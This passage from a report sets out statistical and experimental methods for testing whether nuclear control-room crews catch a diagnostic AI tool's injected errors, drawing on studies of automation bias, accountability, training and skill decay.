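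They also have to choose which correct outputs to count. On the scenario cards, the tool gives ten correct outputs on routine matters before the one being tested. Nearly every crew will accept those ten, so including them would make the false rejection rate misleadingly low. Counting only correct outputs that are as surprising and serious as the wrong ones gives a fairer rate.

With two possible diagnoses, a run can end in eight ways.

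| Crew's first view | Tool's output | Crew's final decision | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Caught |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Missed, and the crew gave up a right view |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Caught |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Missed |
| Right | Right | Right | Accepted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | False rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Corrected |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Not corrected, and also a false rejection |

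The last row affects two rates, so testers should report false rejections separately for crews whose initial judgment was right. Otherwise a high false-rejection rate could mean either that crews distrust good advice or that they are slow to give up their own mistakes.

Raees and Papangelis list the same eight outcomes and show that researchers disagree about how to score them. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only the cases where the person and the AI disagree at first. Their "relative AI reliance" is the same as the correction rate. Their "relative self-reliance" is a catch rate limited to cases where the person started right. It is the share of those cases in which the person keeps the right answer after seeing wrong advice.

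Leaving out cases of initial agreement makes sense for measuring reliance, but in a control room it would exclude the runs in which the crew and the tool both blame the recalibration. Those runs may be the most dangerous, so testers should report the full catch rate as well as relative self-reliance.

The two measures can detect a change that barely shows up in accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was wrong about half of the reviews they saw. People who got only the AI's verdict kept 72% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but adopted only 30% of its corrections. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it, people adopted 39% of the corrections and kept about as many of their own right answers. Final accuracy was 54% in one group and 56% in the other, so accuracy alone would have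 suggested that the highlighting did almost nothing.

Some common measures don't separate good reliance from bad. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. A crew that always switches scores 100%, whether the tool is right or wrong.

### A crew that makes the tool worse

Suppose a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. The crew catches 60% of its errors and rejects 4% of its correct outputs.

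| | Crew accepts | Crew rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| Tool wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |

If every catch leads to the right decision and every false rejection to a wrong one, the crew and tool together are right 912 + 30 = 942 times, whereas the tool alone would have been right 950 times. The crew removed 30 errors but added 38, because the false rejection rate, though small, applies to 19 times as many outputs as the catch rate.

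Shi and colleagues have names for these two effects. The opportunity is the share of all cases in which the human is right and the AI wrong, here 3%. The risk is the share in which the human is wrong and the AI right, here 3.8%. So

accuracy of crew and tool = tool's accuracy + opportunity − risk = 95% + 3% − 3.8% = 94.2%.

An imaginary referee who always knew whether to believe the crew or the tool would be right 98% of the time, three percentage points more often than the tool alone. In general, the referee's gain over the more accurate of the two equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

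Shi and colleagues also measure how far human and AI errors overlap. In this example, the crew is wrong in 5.8% of cases and the tool in 5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 3 cases out of 1,000, but both are wrong in 20. Some of that overlap may come from cases that are hard for anybody, and testing crews without the tool can show how much.

The crew's objections are still worth having, despite the lower accuracy, if a missed error does more than 1.27 times as much damage as a false rejection (38 divided by 30). The damage depends on what the tool recommended. Rejecting a correct "recalibration" diagnosis leads to an unnecessary chemistry sample, whereas rejecting a correct leak warning could be as bad as believing a false all-clear. Testers should therefore count false rejections of warnings separately from false rejections of reassurances.

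### Ability and suspicion

A crew can raise its catch rate just by objecting to more of the tool's advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates this suspicion from the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

The theory treats the crew's doubt about an output as a quantity that varies from case to case. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but the two sets of values overlap, and the crew rejects any output whose doubt passes some threshold. Two numbers describe the crew:

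*d′* = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

*c* = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first number, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average doubt for wrong outputs and for right ones, and it is zero for a crew that can't tell them apart. The second, *c*, shows where the threshold lies. A positive value means the crew is reluctant to reject outputs.

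For the crew in the example, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(4%) is −1.75, so *d′* is about 2.0 and *c* about 0.75. Suppose that after a training course the crew catches 85% of the tool's errors but rejects 17% of its correct outputs. Its *d′* is still about 2.0, but *c* has fallen to about zero, which means the course has made the crew more suspicious but no better at recognising errors.

The calculation also shows that accuracy can be a misleading target. With the same *d′* of 2.0, the crew would get the most cases right, about 960 out of 1,000, by rejecting fewer than 1% of correct outputs, but it would then catch only 32% of the tool's errors. Rewarding crews for accuracy alone would therefore encourage them to let about two thirds of the errors through.

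*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes *d′* for testing how well people check work without their usual automated help. Gan and Gan estimate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without would give *d′* a standard error of about 0.25 for a typical reviewer. Increasing the number of cases without errors to 400 would reduce it to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms, which are rare.

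A full simulator test can't supply hundreds of cases. With 12 wrong outputs and 12 correct ones, the standard error for the crew in the example would be about 0.75, so if the measured *d′* were 2.0, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 3.5. If all 12 crews caught the error, testers couldn't calculate *d′* without an adjustment, because z(100%) is infinite. The measure is better suited to desk exercises, in which each operator can judge many diagnoses.

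It can also show what the crew and the tool add to each other. Here the task is to tell leaks from harmless readings, and testers score the crew alone, the tool alone and the two together. In Gan and Gan's model, independent sources of evidence combine as squares. If the crew's *d′* is 1.5 and the tool's is 2.0, together they should reach

√(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5.

If a crew using the tool reaches only 2.0, the crew has added nothing to the tool. The crew may be deferring to the tool, or both may be relying on the same readings, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A tool that gives only a yes or no also leaves out some of the information behind its answer.

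### Noticing, diagnosing and acting in time

A crew has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act before it is too late. The chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage:

P(success) = P(notices) × P(diagnoses, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having diagnosed)

Suppose 20 crews receive the wrong recalibration diagnosis. Sixteen voice some doubt, 12 of those conclude that the leak is real, and 9 of those order a sample by the deadline. The success rate is 80% × 75% × 75% = 45%.

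Another plant could reach 45% with crews that rarely doubt the tool but act quickly when they do. The remedies would differ. Crews that never doubt the output may need a more prominent reading, and those that doubt it but can't explain the rise may need better training on leaks. Crews that diagnose the leak but act late may be overworked or waiting for permission.

Crews don't always pass through the stages in order. A crew that orders a sample as a precaution, without rejecting the tool's explanation, has acted in time without a diagnosis. When there are more than two possible causes, a crew can also reject the tool's wrong answer but settle on another wrong one, catching the error without solving the problem. The worked example's assumption that every catch leads to the right decision would then be too generous.

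Signal detection doesn't cover timing, as Gan and Gan acknowledge, so testers have to report it separately. Average detection times can mislead because they leave out crews that never notice the error. Suppose three of six crews notice it after 5, 8 and 11 minutes, an average of 8, and the rest never do. With an improved display, two more crews notice it after 25 minutes each. The average rises to about 15 minutes, which makes the better display look worse. It is safer to report what share of all crews noticed the error by 10 minutes, by 20 minutes and by the deadline.

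### What other measurements can add

A catch rate doesn't show why some crews missed the error. The easiest place to look for clues is the simulator's log, which records which pages the crew opened and when. Testers can compare these pages with the ones needed to verify the diagnosis, as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did.

Testers can measure checking whether the tool is right or wrong. If a crew sees ten correct outputs before its only injected error, testers get one observation of whether it catches errors, but the correct outputs give them ten of whether it checks. They can therefore see checking decline during a run without using up the crew's first encounter with an error. But people can open a page without understanding it, as some programmers did in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

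Eye tracking helps with readings that are always on display, because the log doesn't record whether anyone checked them. It gives stronger evidence that a crew didn't use a reading than that they did. If nobody looked at the steam-line trend, the crew almost certainly didn't use it, but a look doesn't prove that anyone noticed the rise. Testers need to track the whole crew, because an operator who never looks at a gauge may hear the reading from a colleague.

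Asking operators questions can measure what they know more directly. O'Hara and colleagues describe a technique in which the simulator stops at an unannounced moment, the displays go blank, and operators answer questions about the state of the plant. Testers then compare the answers with the true values. O'Hara and colleagues prefer this to asking operators to rate their own awareness. In one trial of a rating method, half of the participants seem to have rated how much information the task demanded instead of how well they understood the situation. O'Hara and colleagues also warn against assuming that operators who do nothing haven't noticed a problem, since they may have seen an odd reading and assumed that the instrument had failed.

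In the leak scenario, a question about condenser gas would draw the crew's attention to the reading that contradicts the tool. Testers could therefore ask it just after the 3:00 deadline, in half of the runs, and not measure late catches in those runs. A crew that knows the gas has risen but has still blamed the recalibration shows the strong form of automation bias. If nobody in the crew knows about the rise, the weak form is more likely.

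Recordings of the crew's conversation can show who raised a doubt and why the others dismissed it. But agreement within a crew is poor evidence that the crew is right. Among Shi and colleagues' raters, the level of agreement predicted whether the group's answer was correct with a score of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Confidence ratings have a similar weakness. Raees and Papangelis found that 8 of the 22 studies they reviewed used them, and concluded that the ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. They are still worth collecting, because a crew that misses an error is more likely to check again, for example by ordering a sample, if it feels uneasy than if it feels certain.

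No single measure is enough to establish what happened, so it helps to collect several that can disagree. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) reports on a 2015 workshop of 28 invited experts. Some of them suggested combining a measure of task performance, a measure of something mental, such as workload, and a third measure, such as situation awareness, that helps to interpret the results when the first two conflict. For an injected error, testers could combine the crew's decision, the readings it consulted and its answers to questions asked when the simulator stopped.

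### How many runs?

If every crew catches the injected error, it is tempting to report a catch rate of 100%. But a crew that would miss one error in five can easily catch the only one it meets. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent runs is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

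upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent runs, all caught | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So 12 perfect runs can't rule out a crew population that misses one error in five. With more runs and still no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Bye's comparison implied a miss rate of one in 60,000, which would take about 180,000 runs without a miss to demonstrate.

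With one miss in 12 runs instead of none, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 22% to 34%. To show a miss rate below 5% despite one miss, testers need 93 runs instead of 59.

Catch rates near the middle of the range are even less precise. The 42% catch rate in the earlier scoring example (5 of 12 crews) has a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 72%, which includes the 67% that testers would report if they counted precautionary samples.

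Comparisons between groups need more crews than most people expect. In the example from the previous section, 8 of 12 crews without the tool still blamed the recalibration at the deadline, compared with 3 of 12 with it. If the tool made no difference, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. If 90% of crews would find the leak without the tool and 60% would find it with wrong advice, testers would need about 30 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

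The groups also have to be alike in everything except the tool. Shi and colleagues report two ways they nearly got this wrong. On one set of questions, older data had given them about seven unaided raters per question but only about three assisted ones. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the imbalance reversed the apparent effect of the AI's help until they removed the older data. On another set, their software had discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers from one assisted group. A control-room test could have the same problems if crews without the tool had an extra operator or kept handwritten logs that were harder to score.

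### Why repeated runs count for less

Each crew could do several runs, but these wouldn't be independent. A careful crew tends to be careful every time, so its fifth run reveals less about crews in general than a new crew's first run would. If *n* crews do *k* runs each, and the correlation between runs by the same crew is *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent runs is approximately

*nk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*].

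Suppose 12 crews do 5 runs each and the correlation between runs by the same crew is 0.3. The 60 runs then count as 60 / 2.2, or about 27, independent runs. If the crews caught every error, a tester who treated all 60 runs as independent would report a miss rate below 5%, but could only justify saying it was below about 10%. More runs per crew wouldn't help much, because 12 crews can never count as more than 12 / 0.3 = 40 independent runs.

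The correlation is usually a guess. Testers can't estimate it from a test in which nobody misses anything, so they should show how the limit changes under several plausible values.

A test needs to sample errors as well as crews. If 59 crews all catch the same wrong recalibration diagnosis, the result shows that crews rarely miss that error, but another error could be much harder to catch. Some defects were much harder than others for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. A test with 12 crews and four different errors gives a less precise figure for each error than a test with only one, but it is a better guide to how crews will cope with the tool.

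Repeat runs also can't test how a crew responds to its first injected error, so the 60 runs include only 12 such tests. Suppose crews miss 40% of first errors and 10% of later ones. Over five runs per crew, the average miss rate is 16%, so the report would give a catch rate of 84% even though only 60% of crews caught the first error. Any claim about a reliable tool should be based on the 60% figure.

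A plant that tests all its crews this year will have no untested crews left for next year's version of the tool. Keeping a few back may be worthwhile, even though it makes the current result less precise.

### The argument about pass marks

Control-room validation has long used far fewer crews than these calculations call for. At the 2015 workshop, Cecilia De la Garza of the French utility EDF recommended at least three crews for each round of tests, with 5 to 10 scenarios lasting three or four hours each. Yun Goo Kim described South Korean validations in which three crews each spent a week on seven scenarios. If runs by the same crew had a correlation of 0.3, those 21 runs would count as seven or eight independent ones. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that the existing guidance contains little about how many crews are enough.

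O'Hara and colleagues doubted that validation tests could use the rigorous calculations scientists use to choose a sample size. They left the number of crews to judgement, and said it could be smaller if the operators were similar to each other, if selection and training were strict, or if the system's performance depended little on what people did. Licensed crews may well meet the first two conditions. But the third gives no reason to use fewer crews here, because the test measures whether people catch the tool's errors.

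The experts at the workshop also disagreed about what counts as passing. Robert Fuld of Westinghouse, which designs reactors, wanted people independent of the design to set a few pass-or-fail criteria in advance, based on safety limits. Like O'Hara and colleagues, Fuld saw validation as an attempt to show that a design fails. On this view, confidence should come from thorough preparation and demanding scenarios, not from repeating successful runs.

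Gyrd Skraaning of Halden argued that no formula can turn detailed results into a verdict. Criteria help interpret individual scores, but the validation team then has to weigh all the evidence, much as a court does. Several participants liked the comparison. Others pointed out that it puts a heavy burden on the regulator to be a qualified judge, and that a trial has two opposing sides.

Participants disagreed most sharply about what to conclude when one crew fails. Some held that the validation fails if even a single crew does not meet a basic safety objective. Others thought that one failure without any pattern was an aberration, and that a real design flaw should show up repeatedly.

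For injected errors, we can calculate the risk of each position. The table gives the chance that every crew catches the error, which is required to pass a test that allows no misses.

| True miss rate | 3 crews | 12 crews | 59 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 89% | 55% |
| 5% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 20% | 51% | 7% | Almost 0 |
| 40% | 22% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

If a tool passes only when no crew misses the error, a test with three crews will pass about half of the tools whose errors fool one crew in five. But with 59 crews, the same rule will reject almost half of the tools whose errors fool only one crew in a hundred. Dismissing a single miss as an aberration can be too lenient, because one miss among three crews is what testers should expect if a third of all crews would miss the error.

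Fixing criteria in advance, as Fuld insists, is important for AI tools because people can nearly always find a reason why a particular crew's miss was unusual. But Fuld's confidence in preparation suits equipment whose failures engineers can list, and nobody can list all the wrong answers a language model might give. Skraaning is right that testers should examine everything they have learned. A sensible compromise is to set a few firm limits first, then weigh the rest of the evidence without letting it excuse a breach. For example, high teamwork ratings shouldn't make up for a crew following the tool past a safety limit.

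Whether missing the tool's error should itself count as a breach is less obvious. The workshop's participants discussed a hierarchy of requirements, with plant safety at the top and supporting measures such as workload further down. They proposed pass-or-fail criteria for the top level but didn't agree on whether to use them one level lower, for what people must do. Catching the tool's error belongs on that disputed level. If the safety case relies on the crew to catch the error, missing it should count as a failure even when an automatic system keeps the plant safe.

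### Where a pass mark could come from

A pass mark for the catch rate should depend on how many wrong outputs the plant can tolerate its crews acting on. Roughly,

share of outputs that are wrong and followed = tool's error rate × (1 − catch rate).

If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and the plant can tolerate one followed error per 1,000 outputs, the crew has to catch 98% of errors. Showing this would take 149 independent runs without a miss. If the tool were wrong only once in 1,000 outputs, the plant would meet the target even if the crew caught nothing. Developers could show that the error rate is that low with about 3,000 simulated cases in which the tool made no mistakes. These cases need computing time instead of licensed operators, but they would have to include enough of the dangerous events.

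The plant might also require that a wrong output leave crews no worse at finding the leak than crews that never had the tool. Testers sometimes claim to have met this standard when the difference between two groups is not statistically significant, but with 12 crews in each group, even a large difference may not be significant. The workshop report mentions a stricter method from drug testing, which requires researchers to show that two treatments are equivalent for practical purposes. If 90% of crews find the leak in either group, testers would need about 110 crews in each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than 10 percentage points.

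The workshop report says that ordinary hypothesis testing doesn't work for judging a whole control room, which is fair because that verdict combines hundreds of measurements and many judgements. But testers still need to account for sampling error when they report how often crews missed one type of wrong output, because that figure is a simple proportion.

Some participants suggested Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier evidence. Testers could use this to give desk exercises some weight. For example, they might treat 50 desk judgements, of which operators got 40 right, as equivalent to 10 simulator runs with 8 catches. If 12 crews then all caught the error in the simulator, the estimated miss rate would be about 12%, assuming every miss rate was equally likely at the start. The estimate depends on counting five desk judgements as one run, which is a matter of opinion,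 so testers should publish that choice and show how other choices would change the estimate.

### What a handful of crews can do

Small tests are much better at finding serious weaknesses than at proving that there are none. If 40% of crews would miss an error, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three crews will miss it. The recordings may then show why, which is often more useful to a designer than a precise miss rate. If a well-trained crew misses the error despite good contrary evidence on its screens, that also shows that the tool can mislead competent people.

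If a plant has only six shift crews, testers can run all of them. This removes the uncertainty from sampling crews, but each crew might still do better or worse on another day or with another error. Even if all six crews caught the error, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%.

Because the crews are scarce, it makes sense to begin with three. If any of them misses the error, testers can stop, find out why and let the designers change the display, the tool or the training. The count then has to start again from zero with crews who haven't seen the error, and stopping early leaves nine such crews available. If all three catch the error, testers can continue to 12.

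## Improving detection and checking that it lasts

When a crew misses an injected error, testers need to know why before they change anything. The evidence against the tool's advice may have been hard to find. If it was easy to find, the crew may have ignored or misread it. The crew may also have understood that the evidence contradicted the advice and still followed the advice.

### Finding the cause

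Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a method that can distinguish some of these causes. In their experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid's last diagnosis was wrong. Students had to click on a reading to see it, so the log showed which readings they had checked. As soon as they accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, the program stopped and the researchers asked what the readings had shown.

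Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the readings they needed to disprove it. Four had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and three of them remembered a low nitrogen flow as normal. One student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, without giving a clear reason. Eleven people are too few to show how common each cause is, but five of them would have looked careful in a test that only recorded which readings they opened.

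Testers can do the same with the leak scenario. They should question each operator separately before the crew discusses the run, because one operator may have noticed the rise in condenser gas and failed to convince the others.

| Cause | How testers can tell | What to try | How to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not visible | Experienced operators can't find the error either, even when warned | Put the live condenser-gas reading beside the steam-line trend | Check that warned operators can now find the error, then run new crews |
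| Not looked at | The log shows that nobody opened the radiation page | Practice with tool failures, and a named person to check each serious diagnosis | Place a different error after a long run of correct advice |
| Misread | Someone opened the page but reports that the gas was steady | A clearer trend display, and practice in diagnosing leaks | Test the crew's reading of the instruments with the tool off, then with wrong advice |
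| Seen but not acted on | Someone reports the rise, but the crew still logged a faulty monitor | A rule that conflicting readings require a sample, and practice in challenging the supervisor | Mix wrong advice with surprising but correct advice |

The retest should use a type of error the crew hasn't seen. A crew that has just learned about a false recalibration diagnosis will probably catch another one, even if the remedy hasn't improved its checking in general.

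### Practice with a tool that fails

Some of the best evidence supports letting people practice with real failures of the tool. In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, students whose training included a few failures of a diagnostic aid later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told it could fail.

Reichenbach and colleagues found that seeing an aid fail once could make people better at catching its later errors. They told all their students that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it, then had it give half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid failed at the end of the session, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who had not seen it fail before.

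Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had seen the early failure gradually regained most of their trust in the aid but kept checking it. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, while the others opened 92.0%. A plant therefore can't use a trust questionnaire to tell whether its operators have stopped checking. Two hours is far too short to show whether the habit would last through a year of correct advice.

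Practising with an aid that fails may help people catch only the kind of failure they have practised. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained some students with an aid that twice failed to raise an alarm, and only warned the others that it might fail. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18.2% of the students who had practised overlooked it too, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned.

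At the end of the same test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch for them, but not to question a diagnosis. The study had only 23 usable participants, possibly too few to detect a small benefit. Even so, a plant that wants its crews to catch wrong diagnoses should include some in their training.

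### Instructions and accountability

Telling people to check is much cheaper than giving them practice, but it seems to achieve less. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, the aid gave six wrong directives. Students told they could verify the aid's directives followed an average of 3.84 of the wrong ones, and students told they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A lesson about omission and commission errors reduced the average to 2.59. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every directive made no difference.

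Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka's results suggest that a lesson can reduce it, although students who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Skitka didn't report whether these students also rejected more of the correct directives.

Personal accountability may help more. Pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found the same among students. The link may exist simply because careful people feel more accountable.

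Holding people accountable has had mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students had to identify friendly and enemy forces with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. According to Stein, a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that personal accountability reduced both omission and commission errors, while merely following procedures did not give the same protection. In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, however, holding pilots accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because they already felt accountable.

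Stein recommends making the person who approves an AI finding clearly responsible for whether it is correct. In Cymek's experiments on shared monitoring, partners who expected individual feedback did not reduce their checking, which supports a similar approach. But if the plant blames operators only for following wrong advice, they have a reason to reject anything doubtful. The plant should therefore treat rejecting a correct leak warning as equally serious.

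### Explanations and independent judgement

Developers often hope that explaining a tool's reasoning will help people catch its errors. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested this with clinicians in 13 US states, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to Stein's summary, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

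Explanations can also make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, as they did in a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). Teams in that experiment were no more accurate with explanations than with just the AI's answer and its confidence.

Newer trials give little reason to change that assessment. The AI's explanatory notes made no significant difference in the nursing experiment by Morey and colleagues. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people an AI's two leading answers on 122 items for which the AI had low confidence in its answer. This made people much more accurate on the items the AI got right, but did not meaningfully help them on the 76 it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered parts of each question without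 seeing the AI's answer.

That result somewhat supports making people think independently, but asking them for a full judgement before they see the AI's output can backfire, as it seemed to in the heart-sound trial. Stein still recommends asking for one on the most important findings in nuclear safety reviews, where reviewers have time to form an opinion first.

In a control-room crew, one operator could diagnose the plant without seeing the tool's output while the others used the tool as normal. If the two diagnoses differed, the crew would order a sample before deciding which to believe. Even if the operator later lost confidence in the independent diagnosis, the disagreement would already have triggered the check. This arrangement needs its own test, because it takes an operator's time and could delay an urgent response.

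### More catches and more false rejections

A remedy can raise the catch rate simply by making people more suspicious. A plant that adds a second checker may also find that crews reject more correct advice, just as Cymek's pairs of inspectors raised more false alarms.

The number of extra false rejections for each extra catch depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 10 of 1,000 outputs, and a new training course raises the crew's catch rate from 60% to 80% and its false rejection rate from 2% to 10%. The crew then catches two more errors but rejects 79 more correct outputs, or about 40 for each extra catch. That would be acceptable only if most of the false rejections led to nothing more serious than taking a chemistry sample.

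Testers should measure the catch rate and the false rejection rate before and after any remedy, using the same mix of serious and routine advice. They should also run scenarios in which the crew starts wrong and the tool is right, and measure how often the crew switches to the right answer. A course that raises the catch rate but lowers this correction rate may have taught crews to trust themselves more, even when they are wrong.

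### Why a pass can expire

Crews can change even if the plant and the tool stay the same. Stein warns that how well people oversee an AI tool when an organisation introduces it may not predict how well they oversee it two years later. By then, they may have learned that checking rarely finds anything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes shortcuts that experienced software developers take when they supervise coding agents. Some treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its automated tests. An operator could similarly begin to treat a fluent diagnosis as proof that the tool has read the instruments correctly.

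People can also lose the skill they need to recognise an error. A study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, compared procedures performed without AI before and after clinics introduced an AI that detects growths. Gan and Gan report that the share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so different patients or reduced effort may explain some of the drop. Similarly, airline pilots with more recent flying practice did better in simulator tests of manual flying.

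New operators may never have had the skill. If a plant replaces 15% of its operators each year, almost 40% of its current operators will have joined since a test held three years ago. Some may have used the tool from their first day and seldom diagnosed a leak without it.

The tool's mistakes can also change even without a new version. It may become less accurate if the plant starts operating in conditions that the tool's training data didn't cover. Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the tool by itself on new cases from current work, which could reveal this decline before anyone reports a fault.

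A plant could use the following triggers for a new test.

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or new instructions to the model | Collect the new version's mistakes, then give crews the most convincing ones |
| A change to a sensor, display or procedure | Check whether crews can still find the evidence against a wrong output |
| Use of the tool in new plant conditions | Test the tool alone first, then with crews |
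| Crews open fewer of the readings needed to verify advice | Run a first-failure test after a long series of correct outputs |
| A third of the operators have changed | Test new crews with the tool and without it |
| A crew follows a wrong output in the real plant | Use a similar error that the crew hasn't seen |

One third is an arbitrary limit, and a small plant might choose a lower one because a single supervisor can change how a whole crew works. The plant also needs a fixed date for the next test, since habits can weaken without a noticeable event. In the United States, licensed reactor operators already take an annual operating test, so adding the tool to that test would be a natural first step.

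### How much practice to buy

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show how a better automated checker can leave an organisation detecting fewer errors when the checker fails. Human skill is less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation spends less on having operators practise without it. In their example, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3%. But if the checker fails after a long period of normal operation, people who had the strong checker initially detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for people who had the weak one.

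These figures come from assumptions in the model, not from real organisations. The gap shrinks to six percentage points after ten periods of rebuilding skills, because the organisation resumes training as soon as the checker fails. However, a leak might happen before the training is finished.

A plant can instead start with the share of errors its crews must detect without the tool, then work out how much skill they need in reserve. Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of *d′*, after subtracting the small amount that untrained people would achieve. If a share *q* of this skill survives each month without practice, and new training first helps *L* months after the tool fails, then

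starting skill = required skill / *q*^(*L* − 1).

If crews must detect 80% of leaks while raising false alarms in 5% of harmless cases, they need a *d′* of about 2.5, the square of which is 6.2. Subtracting Gan and Gan's illustrative 0.25 for untrained people leaves a required skill of 5.9. If crews keep 95% of their skill each month and new training helps after four months, they need to start with 5.9 / 0.95³, or about 6.9, which means detecting about 85% of leaks. If they keep only 90% each month, they need to start by detecting about 89%.

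The plant should give its crews enough practice to keep them at that starting level. To find out how much they need, it can test operators without the tool, give them different amounts of practice, and test them again on new cases. Small tests won't reveal a gradual loss, though. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 cases with errors and 100 without are too few to detect the loss that one person in their example suffers in a single period. The plant would therefore need to combine results from many operators or wait longer between tests.

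Existing rules measure practice by time or repetitions. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days. Hours on shift could be a misleading measure of practice for operators who have a diagnostic tool, because they might work all the required hours without making a diagnosis without the tool's help.

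Besides adding practice, a plant could catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. In the model, people who had used the strong checker detected 21.5% of errors at the start of an interruption when they accepted false alarms in 5% of harmless cases, and 50.6% when they accepted them in 20%. When the tool is out of service, a plant could, for example, order a chemistry sample after a smaller rise than usual. It could also slow down or postpone work that depends on a diagnosis.

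Gan and Gan's reserve covers cases where everyone knows the tool has stopped working. A crew with excellent skills without the tool can still defer to a wrong diagnosis from it, so the plant also has to keep testing crews with injected errors.

### Errors hidden in ordinary work

Airport security already tests screeners during their normal shifts. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded image of a gun, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, the system immediately reveals that it was not real. The screener then examines the bag again without it.

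In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more projected items were also more likely to find real ones. But screeners overall found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected items. Some projected images look artificial, so a high score can overstate a screener's ability.

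A moderately reliable score for each screener required about 100 projected items while the items remained challenging. By the end of the four years, average scores had risen and differed less between screeners, and an equally reliable score required 189 items. Screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. A screener at the airport saw about 345 projected items in six months, whereas a crew that got one injected error a month would need more than eight years to reach 100.

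The tests may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen and sometimes added trials that contained a letter and gave feedback. In one experiment, the added trials raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms. In another, students searched for two letters, and those whose added trials contained only one of them got no better at finding the other. Injected errors in a control room might similarly teach crews to look for the errors that testers use most often.

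Stein proposes that organisations periodically insert errors into nuclear safety reviews without telling the reviewers, and track how many they detect. The organisations would also record how often reviewers accept the AI's recommendations and how thoroughly they check them. A falling detection rate could reveal growing automation bias even while the AI's accuracy stayed high. This is sensible for documents because a coordinator can keep a list of the errors and remove them before anyone signs the review.

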